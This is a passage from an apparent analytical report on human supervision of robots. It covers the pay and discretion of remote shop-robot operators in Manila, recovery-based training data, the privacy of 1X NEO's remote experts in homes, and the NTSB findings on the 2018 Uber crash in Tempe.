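The same assumptions raise some doubt about how much work the robots save. According to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Telexistence to Install AI Restocking Robots in 300 Convenience Stores Across Japan*, each robot can replace one to three hours of human work a day, or 300 to 900 hours across 300 shops. Sixty full-time staff supply about 340 hours a day. At the low end, the system would use slightly more human time in Manila than it saved in Japan, and would save money only because labour is cheaper in Manila.

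The recordings are also useful to Telexistence. In a joint announcement with Physical Intelligence, the company behind RECAP, Telexistence promises to supply robots "along with its teleoperation data". The partners want to use the data to automate the recovery work that people now do, such as picking up drinks that have rolled over inside a shelf. In another announcement, with Seven-Eleven Japan, Telexistence (2025) says its shelf-stocking robots already form a "large-scale data collection platform" and that it aims to put humanoids in the shops by 2029.

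Telexistence therefore treats the recordings as its own. In its announcement with Physical Intelligence, it mentions no payment or rights for the people whose movements were recorded. Legal ownership of the recordings depends on the contracts between Telexistence, Astro Robotics and its employees.

The people in Manila teach a model that another company trains in San Francisco, so unlike a HIL-SERL operator, they can't quickly see whether a correction helped. The resulting model may reach their robots months later, or it may make their work unnecessary.

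### What an hour costs

The table compares pay for different kinds of work. The US figures come from job advertisements collected by the website Live in the Future and are less reliable than the others. The Manila figure is converted from monthly pay, assuming a 40-hour week.

| Work | Pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Controlling humanoid robots in the United States, at Figure and 1X | $22–35 |
| Filming chores for data companies, depending on the region | $5–20 |
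| Filming chores in Shandong, China | about $3 |
| Watching and controlling shop robots from Manila | about $1.40–1.80 |

On these figures, people responsible for real machines in shops earn less than people who film themselves doing the laundry.

If Encord pays its operators about as much as Figure and 1X do, an hour's wage is only 2 to 4% of the highest price it charges for an hour of data. The rest has to cover the robot arms, the replica rooms, other staff and any profit. An hour of usable data also takes more than an hour to make, since operators have to reset the scene and delete failed attempts. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, says only a fraction of teleoperation data is useful, partly because people control robots clumsily and often can't feel what the robot is touching.

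### Keeping the mistakes

Deleting spills from the recordings makes sense if the customer trains its robot by behaviour cloning, because the policy would copy them. But if the recordings show only clean pouring, the robot has no examples of what to do when the pot slips, and its errors can compound.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, at Carnegie Mellon University, tested the opposite approach. Their robot has two arms and starts with a policy trained on ordinary demonstrations. The operator takes over as in HG-DAgger, but has to follow two rules:

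1. First move the robot back to a position that is familiar from the demonstrations, and then finish the current step of the task. Hu and colleagues call the first part recovery and the second part correction.
2. End the attempt after the intervention, so that no time goes into recording later steps from situations the policy wouldn't have reached by itself.

Software overlays the camera picture with a map of where the grippers spent their time in the demonstrations, which shows the operator the "familiar" areas.

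A recovery may undo progress. If the hanger has missed the collar of a shirt, the operator pulls it out again instead of trying to push it in from a bad angle. A robot that learns to retreat like this can then try again. Hu and colleagues argue that retreating is easier to learn than inserting the hanger, because there are many good positions to retreat to and only one narrow way into the collar.

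Retries can make a robot much more likely to complete a long task. Suppose a task has five steps and the robot has a 60% chance of succeeding at each. With one try per step, it completes the task 0.6⁵ ≈ 8% of the time. If it can always recover from a failure and gets three independent tries per step, its chance of succeeding at each step rises to 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%, and it completes the task about 72% of the time. Real retries are less independent, since a robot that misjudges the collar once may misjudge it the same way again.

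Ordinary recordings contain few recoveries. In a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, 3.68% of the recordings contained one.

The best-known result is for putting a shirt on a hanger and hanging it on a rack:

| System | Training data for the task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| ALOHA Unleashed | 89 hours of demonstrations | 75% |
| GR-3 | 116 hours of demonstrations, plus images and text | about 64% |
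| RaC | 5 hours of demonstrations, recoveries and corrections | 78.3% |

Hu and colleagues describe this as the same performance with a tenth of the data. The nominal saving is even larger compared with ALOHA Unleashed, at about 18 times. However, the three systems came from different laboratories and used different robots and policies, so the table can't isolate the effect of the recordings. When Hu and colleagues collected plain demonstrations themselves and trained the same kind of policy on them, RaC was at least twice as efficient, so twofold is the better estimate of what the rules contribute. RaC also consistently beat HG-DAgger, although both used live interventions.

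Those five hours don't include all the operator's time, either. Attempts that the robot finished alone went into the training data without counting towards the budget, though somebody had to be ready to step in. The team also needed six rounds of collecting and retraining for the shirt. An hour of recovery data therefore takes more work to produce than an hour of coffee-pouring data, and if it takes twice as much, needing half as many hours saves no work overall.

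Hu and colleagues also found that success rates rose with the average number of recoveries in successful attempts. They compare this to language models that do better when they reason for longer. But the policies that recovered more often came from later rounds and were trained on more data, so retrying may explain only some of the improvement. In the simulated task, RaC's successful attempts took the longest, which would lower throughput in a factory.

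The staff in Manila take over only when a robot has gone wrong, so almost everything they record starts from a real mistake. Such data is scarce in DROID, and companies get it from some of the lowest-paid people in the industry.

### Filming chores without a robot

Micro1, a company in Palo Alto, collects training data without robots. It gives people a head strap for a camera and a list of chores to film, such as cooking, cleaning and gardening. Yang reports that about 4,000 people in 71 countries send it more than 160,000 hours of video a month. One hour of Encord's most expensive data costs as much as the wages for 50 to 200 hours of filming. However, the founder of another data company, Objectways, told Yang that only about half the footage he receives is usable.

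The best result so far comes from Nvidia. According to Yang, the company reported in February 2026 that adding more than 20,000 hours of first-person video to its training raised success rates by more than 50% on tasks such as rolling T-shirts, unscrewing bottle caps and using a syringe. This is good evidence that video helps, but it doesn't show how much another 20,000 hours would add, or how much Nvidia would have gained by spending the same money on teleoperation.

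Companies are collecting more data on the assumption that the gains will continue. Rest of World reported in June 2026 that the Chinese retailer JD.com is working with the city of Suqian to collect 10 million hours of training data in two years. Arian Sadeghi of Micro1 thinks robots will probably need billions of hours. Micro1 would need more than 500 years to collect one billion hours at its current rate.

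Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told Rest of World that the idea of copying the growth of language models this way is "just very unproven". Teleoperation results give some reason for his doubt. After training on thousands of demonstrations, ALOHA Unleashed succeeded with the shirt 75% of the time. Alexander Verl, who chairs research at the International Federation of Robotics, told Yang that robots fold T-shirts successfully 70 or 80% of the time, which is too low for his industrial partners.

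### Could teleoperation become marginal?

Several people in the business expect teleoperation to become less important. It needs a robot for every operator, and a robot in a training centre is exposed to little of the variety found in real kitchens and shops. Puneet Jindal, co-founder of the data company Labellerr AI, told Yang that filming people is the obvious choice for the next three years. After that, he thinks better simulation, or software that turns YouTube videos into first-person footage, could replace it.

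The cloud provider AWS says in an article that teleoperation makes Telexistence's current models work but has a "fundamental ceiling". It recommends world models, which learn to predict what will happen next in a scene and could let a robot practise without a physical shop. AWS sells the computing power for such models, so it would benefit if companies adopted them.

The opposing argument is that a video of hands doesn't record the information about contact that a robot most needs. It shows that somebody opened a fridge, but not how hard they pulled. Simulation also generally works less well for tasks that involve handling physical objects.

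A second reason to expect teleoperation to last, even if video becomes very good, is that robots make different mistakes from the people who film chores. A robot's mistakes also change with every new version of its policy. Hu and colleagues suggest that failures staged by people may not match the ones a policy would produce. Somebody has to run the policy to find those failures, and a person or a program such as UniIntervene has to help the robot recover from them.

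So video is likely to replace many of the clean demonstrations that Flores records before it replaces the recoveries that people perform from Manila. ABI Research's *Teleoperation Minimizes Risk for Physical AI Ventures* argues that the gaps in robots' abilities may never fully close, which would make teleoperation permanent. But robots are already taking over some of the simpler recoveries. FamilyMart is introducing shelf-stocking robots that can automatically reposition fallen bottles, as Qazinform's *Robots set to restock beverage shelves in Japan* reports.

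### What the operators may decide

In a training centre, the operator is already controlling the robot, so it does little that they didn't command. Operators can still cause accidents, and Potter mentions cases in which people forgot that they were controlling a robot and suddenly moved in a way it couldn't handle. Their control over the training data is more important. When Flores deletes an attempt, the robot is never trained on it.

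Other operators have less discretion. *Robot Operator*, a foundit advertisement for a job in Makati, the business district of Metro Manila, is for someone to carry out precise sequences of tasks under "strict operational protocols". Consistent recordings require this discipline. Supervision also requires someone who will interrupt the sequence when it looks wrong, and a company that counts only usable recordings gives its operators a reason not to interrupt.

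Telexistence's 2023 job advertisement, *VR Operator*, gives the fullest account of a supervisor's duties. The operator checks that all robots are working, sends commands to restock drinks, fixes errors through the headset and passes hardware and software faults to a technical team. They also report problems and suggest improvements. The advertisement doesn't list stopping a robot or taking it out of service among these duties.

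Taking control presumably interrupts the robot's task, so the operators have some power to stop it in practice. But they may not have the authority to keep a robot switched off, or to hold back an update that is causing trouble in thirty shops. The advertisement leaves those decisions to somebody else, so a supervisor who sees the same fault on several robots can only report it and hope that the technical team reacts.

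The headset also limits what the operator can notice. Someone standing next to a robot arm can hear a motor strain and see a customer or colleague come through the door. A remote operator has only the camera views from the robot they have chosen to look at. They can easily spot a fallen can but may miss one leaking slowly behind it.

The job required no experience with VR. Telexistence offered paid training and considered experience in call centres or technical support useful. That is reasonable for picking up cans, which mostly takes practice. It would be too little preparation for operating a robot strong enough to hurt someone, unless the training covered emergencies as well as the controls.

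### What changes when the work moves abroad

Telexistence is named after a concept its chairman, Susumu Tachi, proposed in 1980, that a person could be present and act somewhere other than where their body is. Logic's *The Body Shop* describes his idea of a Japanese factory that never closes, with three shifts of remote workers in Nigeria, Japan and Mexico. The workers would stay in their own countries, which Tachi sees as a way to avoid problems with immigration.

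Employers give practical reasons for using remote operators. Juan Paolo Villonco, who founded Astro Robotics, says people willing to stack shelves in Japan are hard to find and expensive. Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023) presents the partnership with Telexistence as a chance for Filipinos to work in Japan's economy without moving there. The job advertisement promises health insurance, overtime pay and a route to supervisory jobs, and it tells applicants to stop applying for boring outsourcing work.

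The pay in that advertisement was ₱15,000 to ₱16,000 a month. Filipino call-centre workers earn from ₱15,000 to over ₱120,000, according to Fortune, so the robot operators started at the bottom of that range. The Korean OhmyNews article *편의점과 로보택시, 노동의 자동화란?* says many of the operators have computer science degrees and calls their jobs insecure. Operators also risk cybersickness, the nausea and dizziness that VR can cause.

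Jose Mari Lanuza of the Sigla Research Center, a think tank in Manila, told Rest of World that technology companies are in "a race to the bottom" for cheap labour. The research platform Just Tech says that minimum wages have in effect become lifelong wages in many parts of Asia. DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reports that factory workers in India wear cameras that record their movements for robot training, and that many fear surveillance and losing their jobs.

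Workers' own accounts are more mixed. Flores says the repetition can be uncomfortable and objects to the idea that his work is easy. He also invents new coffee-pouring challenges for the robot. Gao Bo, a mother in her 50s in Shandong, films her chores for six hours a day. She told Rest of World that nobody had ever paid her to cook and do laundry before.

The employers are right that these jobs didn't exist before, and Lanuza's complaint is about what they pay, so the two sides agree on more than it seems. They disagree most about how long the jobs will last. Telexistence's own announcement supports the critics here, since the company's stated aim is to make the manual work fully autonomous. Lionel Robert, a robotics professor at the University of Michigan, criticises the move from doing a job to watching a machine do it, but expects people to remain necessary.

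At Manila wages, a company could afford to have several people watch the robots that one person would watch in Tokyo. But the ratio of up to 50 robots per person suggests that companies have mostly not spent the savings from moving the work on extra supervision.

Responsibility also becomes harder to trace. A robot in a Tokyo shop might injure an employee after a remote operator takes over clumsily. The operator works for Astro Robotics, the robot comes from Telexistence, the shop belongs to a third company, and the policy may soon come from Physical Intelligence. The operator can explain what they saw and did, but they probably can't explain why the policy acted as it did before they took over, or get it changed.

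Encord's plans show how experience can be lost when the work of supervising robots moves. The company wants to open a centre in Hayward, California, where hundreds of operators will control working robots remotely and learn where they succeed and fail. Its co-founder Ulrik Hansen told the Los Angeles Times that once those patterns are clear, the work can move to cheaper places abroad or in the Midwest. The new operators would inherit written instructions for the failures the first group saw. A later version of the policy could fail in other ways, when the operators with the most practice at recognising problems were no longer supervising it.

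## 1X NEO: remote operators in private homes

1X, an American company with Norwegian roots, wants its remote operators to work inside customers' homes, whereas the operators in Manila look into shop refrigerators. It sells the operators' help as a feature. Its humanoid robot, NEO, is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and has a soft body under a knitted suit. 1X opened orders on 28 October 2025, at $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to rent.

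*NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), the launch announcement, describes a robot that folds laundry, organises shelves and tidies rooms while its owner relaxes or is out. The announcement says that from the first day the robot can open the door for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night. For a chore it doesn't know, the owner can book a "1X Expert" to guide it, and the robot learns while doing the job.

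### How an Expert Mode session works

SMARTmania, a Czech technology site, gives the fullest account of Expert Mode, 1X's name for this remote operation:

1. The owner chooses a chore and schedules a session. The expert can't connect at any other time.
2. When the time comes, the owner lets the expert in with a voice command or on a phone.
3. The expert, a 1X employee in the United States, puts on a VR headset and steers the robot. Two wide-angle cameras in its head show the home from about an adult's eye height.
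4. Rings of light in place of the robot's ears change colour for as long as the expert is connected.
5. 1X can use the session to improve the model that runs on every NEO, unless the owner has refused.

According to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, the lights turn blue, the expert also hears what the robot hears, and the owner can end a task at any time. The owner can also put on a headset and pilot the robot from anywhere in the world.

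1X writes on its product page, *NEO*, that an expert can "remotely supervise" the robot, which could mean either of two arrangements. The expert might steer every movement, but that is operating the robot, and the recording is a demonstration, much like Flores pouring coffee at Encord. It would be supervision if NEO's own policy were running and the expert took over only when something went wrong. The difference matters for training because only this second arrangement records recoveries from the robot's own mistakes.

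Bernt Børnich, 1X's founder and chief executive, says NEO can't pick up anything hot, sharp or very heavy, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. SMARTmania adds that 1X will block all cooking at first.

### What NEO has done by itself

The best-known independent test of NEO is Joanna Stern's for The Wall Street Journal, from late October 2025. Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025) quotes her account, in which NEO took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher. According to SMARTmania, it took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge. A person wearing a headset controlled all these movements.

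The test therefore doesn't measure NEO's own skills, but it does suggest that working remotely through the robot is slow, even when a person makes every decision. A trained policy might be faster, since the policies in several of the laboratory experiments became faster than the people who taught them.

Evidence of NEO working alone comes from 1X, whose videos show the robot taking a mug from someone and carrying it to the kitchen, watering a plant and putting away dishes. In January 2026, 1X presented a world model meant to replace experts on some unfamiliar tasks. The model generates a short video of how the task should look, and software converts the video into movements. In demonstrations, NEO ironed a shirt and scrubbed a plate, but it struggled with pouring and drawing.

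Planning five seconds of movement took twelve seconds of computation. At that rate, two minutes of shirt folding would need almost five minutes of computation. The delay also matters for safety, because the plan won't account for a toddler who walks in after the computation starts. The robot therefore needs a faster system that can stop it.

1X publishes no figure for how much of the work NEO does without help, and OODA Loop notes that the company hasn't specified which functions will be fully autonomous at launch. But Børnich acknowledged that human operators will do most of the work at first, according to The Jerusalem Post.

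Any figure for how much NEO does by itself would depend heavily on how 1X counted. Suppose that in one week NEO opens the door, fetches something or turns off the lights 37 times, at half a minute each, and a remote expert spends three hours using it to do two longer chores. NEO has then done 37 of 39 tasks by itself, or 95%, but it has worked alone for only 18.5 of 198.5 minutes, or 9% of the time. A company could truthfully advertise the 95% to a buyer who mainly wants the longer chores done, even though the expert did all of those.

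Figure, a competitor, reported in September 2026 that its humanoids completed 56% of attempts at tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes where they had not trained, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. An attempt counted as completed only if the robot finished the whole task. This result comes from the company's own tests, but it is more useful to a buyer because it gives some idea of how often the robot will fail.

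### Have customers received any robots?

As of early October 2026, there is no clear evidence that a paying customer has a NEO at home. 1X (2026) announced on 30 April that its factory in Hayward, California, had started full production, with capacity for 10,000 robots a year. The first robots were going to the company's research laboratory and to "Internal Home Testing", which according to SMARTmania means employees' homes. 1X planned to ship the first robots to customers later in 2026. In the autumn, Market Business News still described 1X's dates as plans rather than evidence of widespread use in homes.

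1X says it sold its entire first year of production, 10,000 robots, in five days. But a pre-order takes only a $200 deposit on a $20,000 robot, and under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) the customer can get the deposit back until two weeks after the company invites them to buy. The pre-orders therefore show a lot of interest, but they don't show that 10,000 households have decided to let a remote operator into their homes.

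This also means most of the arguments about NEO are about promises. Employees who test a robot at home have agreed to work for the company that made it, so their experience won't establish how ordinary families and their visitors will react.

### Data in exchange for a better robot

Børnich describes the arrangement as a kind of social contract in which people who buy NEO in 2026 should expect to supply data from their homes. Wilkins quotes him in *$20,000 Robot Servant Comes With a Major Catch* as saying, "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better."

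There is a good technical case for this. Every home contains different objects in different places, and people keep moving them. Discussing an earlier version of the robot in Freethink's *Humanoid helpers are now entering our homes*, Børnich said that intelligence comes from diversity and that seeing the same thing every day doesn't make anyone very smart.

1X also has a financial reason to want the robot to learn quickly. If a subscriber booked an expert for an hour a day, the wages alone would come to $660 a month at $22 an hour, the lowest US wage advertised for such work. The subscription brings in $499 a month. Expert Mode can be profitable only if customers use it sparingly or need it less over time.

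Accounts differ on whether buyers can decline. Ynetnews' *NEO* says the first buyers have to agree to a "contract" that lets employees see inside their homes. But TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes 1X's FAQ as telling owners who don't want to help improve NEO that "you can always opt out". A remote expert has to see the laundry to fold it, so anyone who wants that help has to let somebody look. The opt-out may instead cover what 1X does with the data afterwards.

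Børnich has also described privacy as a sliding scale, with the robot working better for owners who share more data. However, 1X says that NEO works without data sharing and that software updates will add new abilities. An owner who refuses to share could therefore still benefit from what the robot learned in other people's homes. If every owner refused, the social contract would fail, so 1X depends on most owners leaving sharing on.

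### What the owner can refuse

1X makes four main promises about privacy, and each leaves something out.

| Promise | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Software can blur people in the expert's view | Letters on the table, and probably voices |
| The owner can close rooms such as the bedroom or bathroom to the robot | NEO can't clean those rooms by itself either |
| When NEO works alone, 1X's servers don't store the sensor data it sends | A record of what went wrong |
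| The owner can stop 1X from using their data to improve the robot | What the model has already learned |

The last promise can't easily reverse training that has already happened. 1X could delete a recording and leave it out of the next round of training, but the current model would keep whatever it had learned from that recording.

The blurring could also make the expert's work less safe. The expert can't tell from a blurred face that somebody is frightened or in pain, and needs to see a child's hands clearly when handing the child a cup. 1X's promise covers only the expert's view, so the recordings that 1X trains on may or may not be blurred.

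The legal documents from the launch offer little support for these promises. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (27 October 2025) deals mainly with the company's website, including cookies, payment details and job applications, and doesn't cover pictures from a robot's cameras. Anyone who places a pre-order must consent to this policy. The pre-order terms also describe the product information on the site as a "general illustration", not a warranty. Buyers see the terms of sale only when they are about to pay. Those terms, or a later privacy policy, may contain binding versions of the promises, and a careful buyer would check before paying.

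### People who never agreed

A dinner guest hasn't agreed to the session that the owner booked. Opening the door for visitors is one of the first tasks NEO is supposed to do alone, so a guest may meet the robot before meeting anyone else. The blue lights help only people who know what they mean. Because the owner can approve the expert's access by phone, a session can take place when only a babysitter and two children are home.

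In the children's section of its privacy policy, 1X states that its website is not directed at children and that it doesn't knowingly collect their personal information. That makes sense for an online shop, but it doesn't explain what happens when a robot folds laundry in a room where a child is playing. 1X responds to such worries by saying that the owner controls when an expert connects, where the robot may go and whether people appear blurred. A guest can only ask the owner to use these controls.

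The same is true of other adults in the home. Someone who can pilot NEO from anywhere can also use it to watch a partner who never wanted the robot. In Expert Mode, at least, a company employee controls the camera instead of the owner.

BGR reports the usual defence of remote operators, that people already give up privacy when they let in a cleaner or an electrician. The comparison is fair for an ordinary owner, who may well prefer an employee watching a blurred picture to a stranger with a key. But an operator's video can be replayed, unlike a cleaner's visit, and guests who could see a cleaner and leave the room may not know that an operator is watching.

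In 2020, test versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 vacuum cleaner photographed testers' homes, with their consent, to collect training data. Contract workers in Venezuela labelled the objects in the pictures, and some of them shared photos in closed social media groups, including one of a woman on the toilet. iRobot and the company in charge of the labelling said that sharing the photos broke their agreements. Careful selection of NEO's remote operators wouldn't prevent a similar leak by workers who handle the recordings later.

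### When a stranger gets in

Someone who hacked a NEO could spy on a family, as they could with a hacked camera, but could also unlock the front door. According to its specifications, the robot can lift 70 kilograms and move its hands at up to 8 metres per second. TechRadar found many Reddit users worried that somebody could ransack a home by remote control.

Børnich acknowledges that security breaches are always a risk, and he points to several layers of protection against harm to people. In its privacy policy, 1X also warns that "no system is 100% secure", though it is referring to personal information. The robot's soft body and low-energy movements don't depend on the software, so they should reduce injuries whoever is in control, but they don't prevent theft or spying.

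Requiring the owner's approval protects against a curious employee, but much less against someone who has stolen the owner's phone, because the thief could approve a session or perhaps pilot the robot directly. Under the privacy policy, 1X may also share personal information with law enforcement to comply with lawful requests, so not storing recordings would protect privacy better than promising to safeguard them.

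### Knowing who is in control

In October 2024, Tesla showed its Optimus humanoids at an event where they poured drinks and chatted with guests. People were remotely controlling part of what the robots did, but Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, didn't mention it on stage. Guests could easily have concluded that the robots had learned to serve drinks on their own. 1X has been much more open, because it mentioned remote operation in its launch announcement and put lights on the robot that show when it is happening.

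The Robot Report argues that openness about teleoperation would increase consumers' trust. It also cites Kyle Vogt, who co-founded the robotaxi company Cruise and now runs a home-robot startup. He is more relaxed about privacy, pointing out that people used Airbnb and Uber despite privacy concerns because they were convenient and cheap.

A buyer can know that experts sometimes control NEO and still not know which chores it has learned. Jang and colleagues list laundry, shelves and tidying as things NEO does, then explain that an expert can guide it through chores it doesn't know. They don't say which of the listed chores require this help. People in the room can see from the lights when an expert is in control, but an owner who comes home to folded shirts can't. A log in the app could show how many minutes an expert was in control during each chore. 1X could also add up the logs from all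 homes to calculate how much NEO does autonomously, a figure it doesn't publish.

### A dropped pan

Three parties could count as NEO's supervisor, and each has a different view of the robot.

| | Can see | Can stop | Effect on what NEO learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The robot and the room, when at home | Any task or session | Chooses which chores to book, and may refuse data sharing |
| Expert | The camera picture, during a session | The robot's movements, during a session | Provides the example to copy |
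| 1X | Shared recordings and whatever owners report | An update, for every robot | Decides what goes into the next version |

Suppose the owner has gone to work and NEO is putting away clean dishes by itself, with no remote operator session running. It takes a cold frying pan out of the dishwasher, and the pan slips and cracks a floor tile.

No expert is supervising, because the owner hasn't approved a connection, and an expert can't even look at the damage until the owner does. 1X may have received some sensor data while NEO was working, but it has promised not to store it. Only the owner is left to supervise. 1X's FAQ says users "should remain attentive during operation", according to TechRadar's *You can pre-order this charming Neo Home Robot today*. Yet in its launch announcement, 1X invites them to schedule chores and "come back to a cleaner space every day". An owner who is away at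 a meeting could do both only by watching the robot through the app.

When the pan falls, the person responsible for watching is elsewhere, and nobody can stop the robot from stepping on the broken tile. An owner in the next room would have heard the crash and could have ended the task. To prevent the drop, the owner would have had to stand beside the robot and notice the poor grip in time, which takes almost as much effort as putting the pan away themselves.

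The robot may not learn anything from the accident either. Nobody corrected the grip, and nobody marks the attempt as a failure unless the owner reports it. The owner can later book an expert to put the pans away properly, which gives NEO a clean demonstration but no example of a pan starting to slip. The promise not to store data protects the household's privacy, but it also means there is no recording of the accident, which would be the most useful data for preventing the next drop.

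An expert who dropped the same pan during a session would have noticed at once, stopped and picked it up. With the owner's permission, 1X could then train on the recovery. People therefore supervise NEO most closely when they are steering it and least when it acts on its own policy.

1X could notice some faults that individual owners could not. Suppose 10,000 robots each put away five pans a day and drop one in a thousand. A software update weakens their grip, and they start to drop one in a hundred. Each owner would see a dropped pan about every 20 days, which could easily be mistaken for bad luck. Across all the homes, drops would rise from 50 a day to 500, so 1X could spot the problem within a day and withdraw the update, provided that the robots or their owners report each drop. 1X would need only a daily count of dropped objects to do this, with no pictures from inside anyone's home.

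## The Tempe crash and robotaxi remote assistance: people as the safeguard

1X expects NEO's owners to stay attentive while the robot works by itself. Self-driving cars, which are also robots, have the fullest public record of how well people stay attentive in that role. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

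The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) breaks the Tempe crash down into fractions of a second.

### What the car detected

The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software then kept changing how it classified her.

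| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, then driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Standing still or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then riding along the next lane |
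| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path: an emergency |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The car sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually |

The sensors tracked Herzberg the whole time. The software predicted where an object would go next from its type and its earlier positions. But whenever the software changed an object's type, it discarded the earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object even though she was walking steadily across the road.

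The software also couldn't predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk unless it had continuously classified them as a pedestrian, which it never did with Herzberg. Uber knew that people crossed there and elsewhere. Its operators routinely encountered people crossing this way and practised for it on a closed course with motorised dummies.

### Why it didn't brake

After the software detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the danger and the operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert the operator when the pause began.

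The software was designed to brake hard after the pause only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow gradually, even if braking hard could have made the impact less severe.

The effect of the one-second pause can be roughly estimated from the NTSB's figures. When the pause began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Police tests found that it could brake at 0.92 g, which would have stopped it from its speed at that moment in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so immediate full braking might not have prevented the collision, but any impact would have been much slower than the actual 39 mph.

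The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on and perfect sensors. In 20 simulations that varied Herzberg's movements, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Independent tests on a closed course found that a standard car of the same model would have stopped in time or slowed down a lot.

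Uber had therefore disabled one automatic safeguard and restricted another. Its main protection in an emergency was the operator.

### What the operator was doing

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had instructions to keep her hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. A camera in the car recorded where she looked. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds straight. She looked down again six seconds before the impact, looked up with about one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

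Records show that her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and the NTSB concluded that this phone was distracting her. Her lawyers disagreed, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). They said she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone while the show played on another phone on the passenger seat.

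The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and could probably have avoided hitting her or at least reduced the impact.

Vasquez did respond to an alert about 19 minutes before the crash, which warned her that the software was switching itself off. She took control three seconds later, reported the event on a tablet, and switched the software back on. In the crash, Uber's software recognised the problem too late, and the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. An alarm can make up for a supervisor's inattention only if the software recognises the problem early enough.

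### From two operators to one

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. After installing a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Vasquez had started her training as the second person in the car.

The NTSB found that removing the second operator took away a layer of protection. That person could have spotted a hazard and reminded the first operator to watch the road. The remaining operator had more to do and sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

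The change to one operator per car probably also made it harder to catch anyone using a phone, because no colleague was there to report it. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules. Uber fired nine and gave the other nine more training. The investigators found no sign that Uber had reviewed any video of Vasquez before the crash.

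The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency, all of which it traced to the company's inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, as contributing factors.

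When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second pause. In Uber's simulation, its newer software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented the crash.

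### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

The NTSB describes long distractions like Vasquez's as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which a person monitors an automated system too loosely, usually because it seldom fails. It cites studies of simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation, and notes that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Improving a robot can therefore make its supervisor more likely to miss the failures that remain.

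People also lose concentration when they have no phone to look at. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial in small steps, about one per second. The pointer made a double step twelve times in each half hour, and they had to respond each time. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and 26 to 28% in each of the next three.

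Mackworth's participants had a duller view than a driver, but they had something to detect every two and a half minutes on average. Emergencies like the one in Tempe are much rarer. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make the human part of a job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people to do the rest, watch the machine, and take over when it fails. As with UniIntervene++, people get out of practice at taking over but still have to handle the hardest cases. Bainbridge concluded that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training. She also cited Mackworth's work to argue that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for much longer than half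 an hour when very little happens.

The Tempe crash supports her point about attention better than her point about practice. Vasquez had at least three weeks of training, and the NTSB ruled out lack of experience or knowledge as a factor. A more skilled driver who was looking at a phone would probably also have hit Herzberg.

Mackworth's participants, though, missed signals while trying to see them, whereas the NTSB calls Vasquez's 26.5-second look at the console a deliberate distraction. Complacency can help explain why looking away seemed safe after so many uneventful trips, but it doesn't mean Vasquez had no choice.

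### Who took the blame

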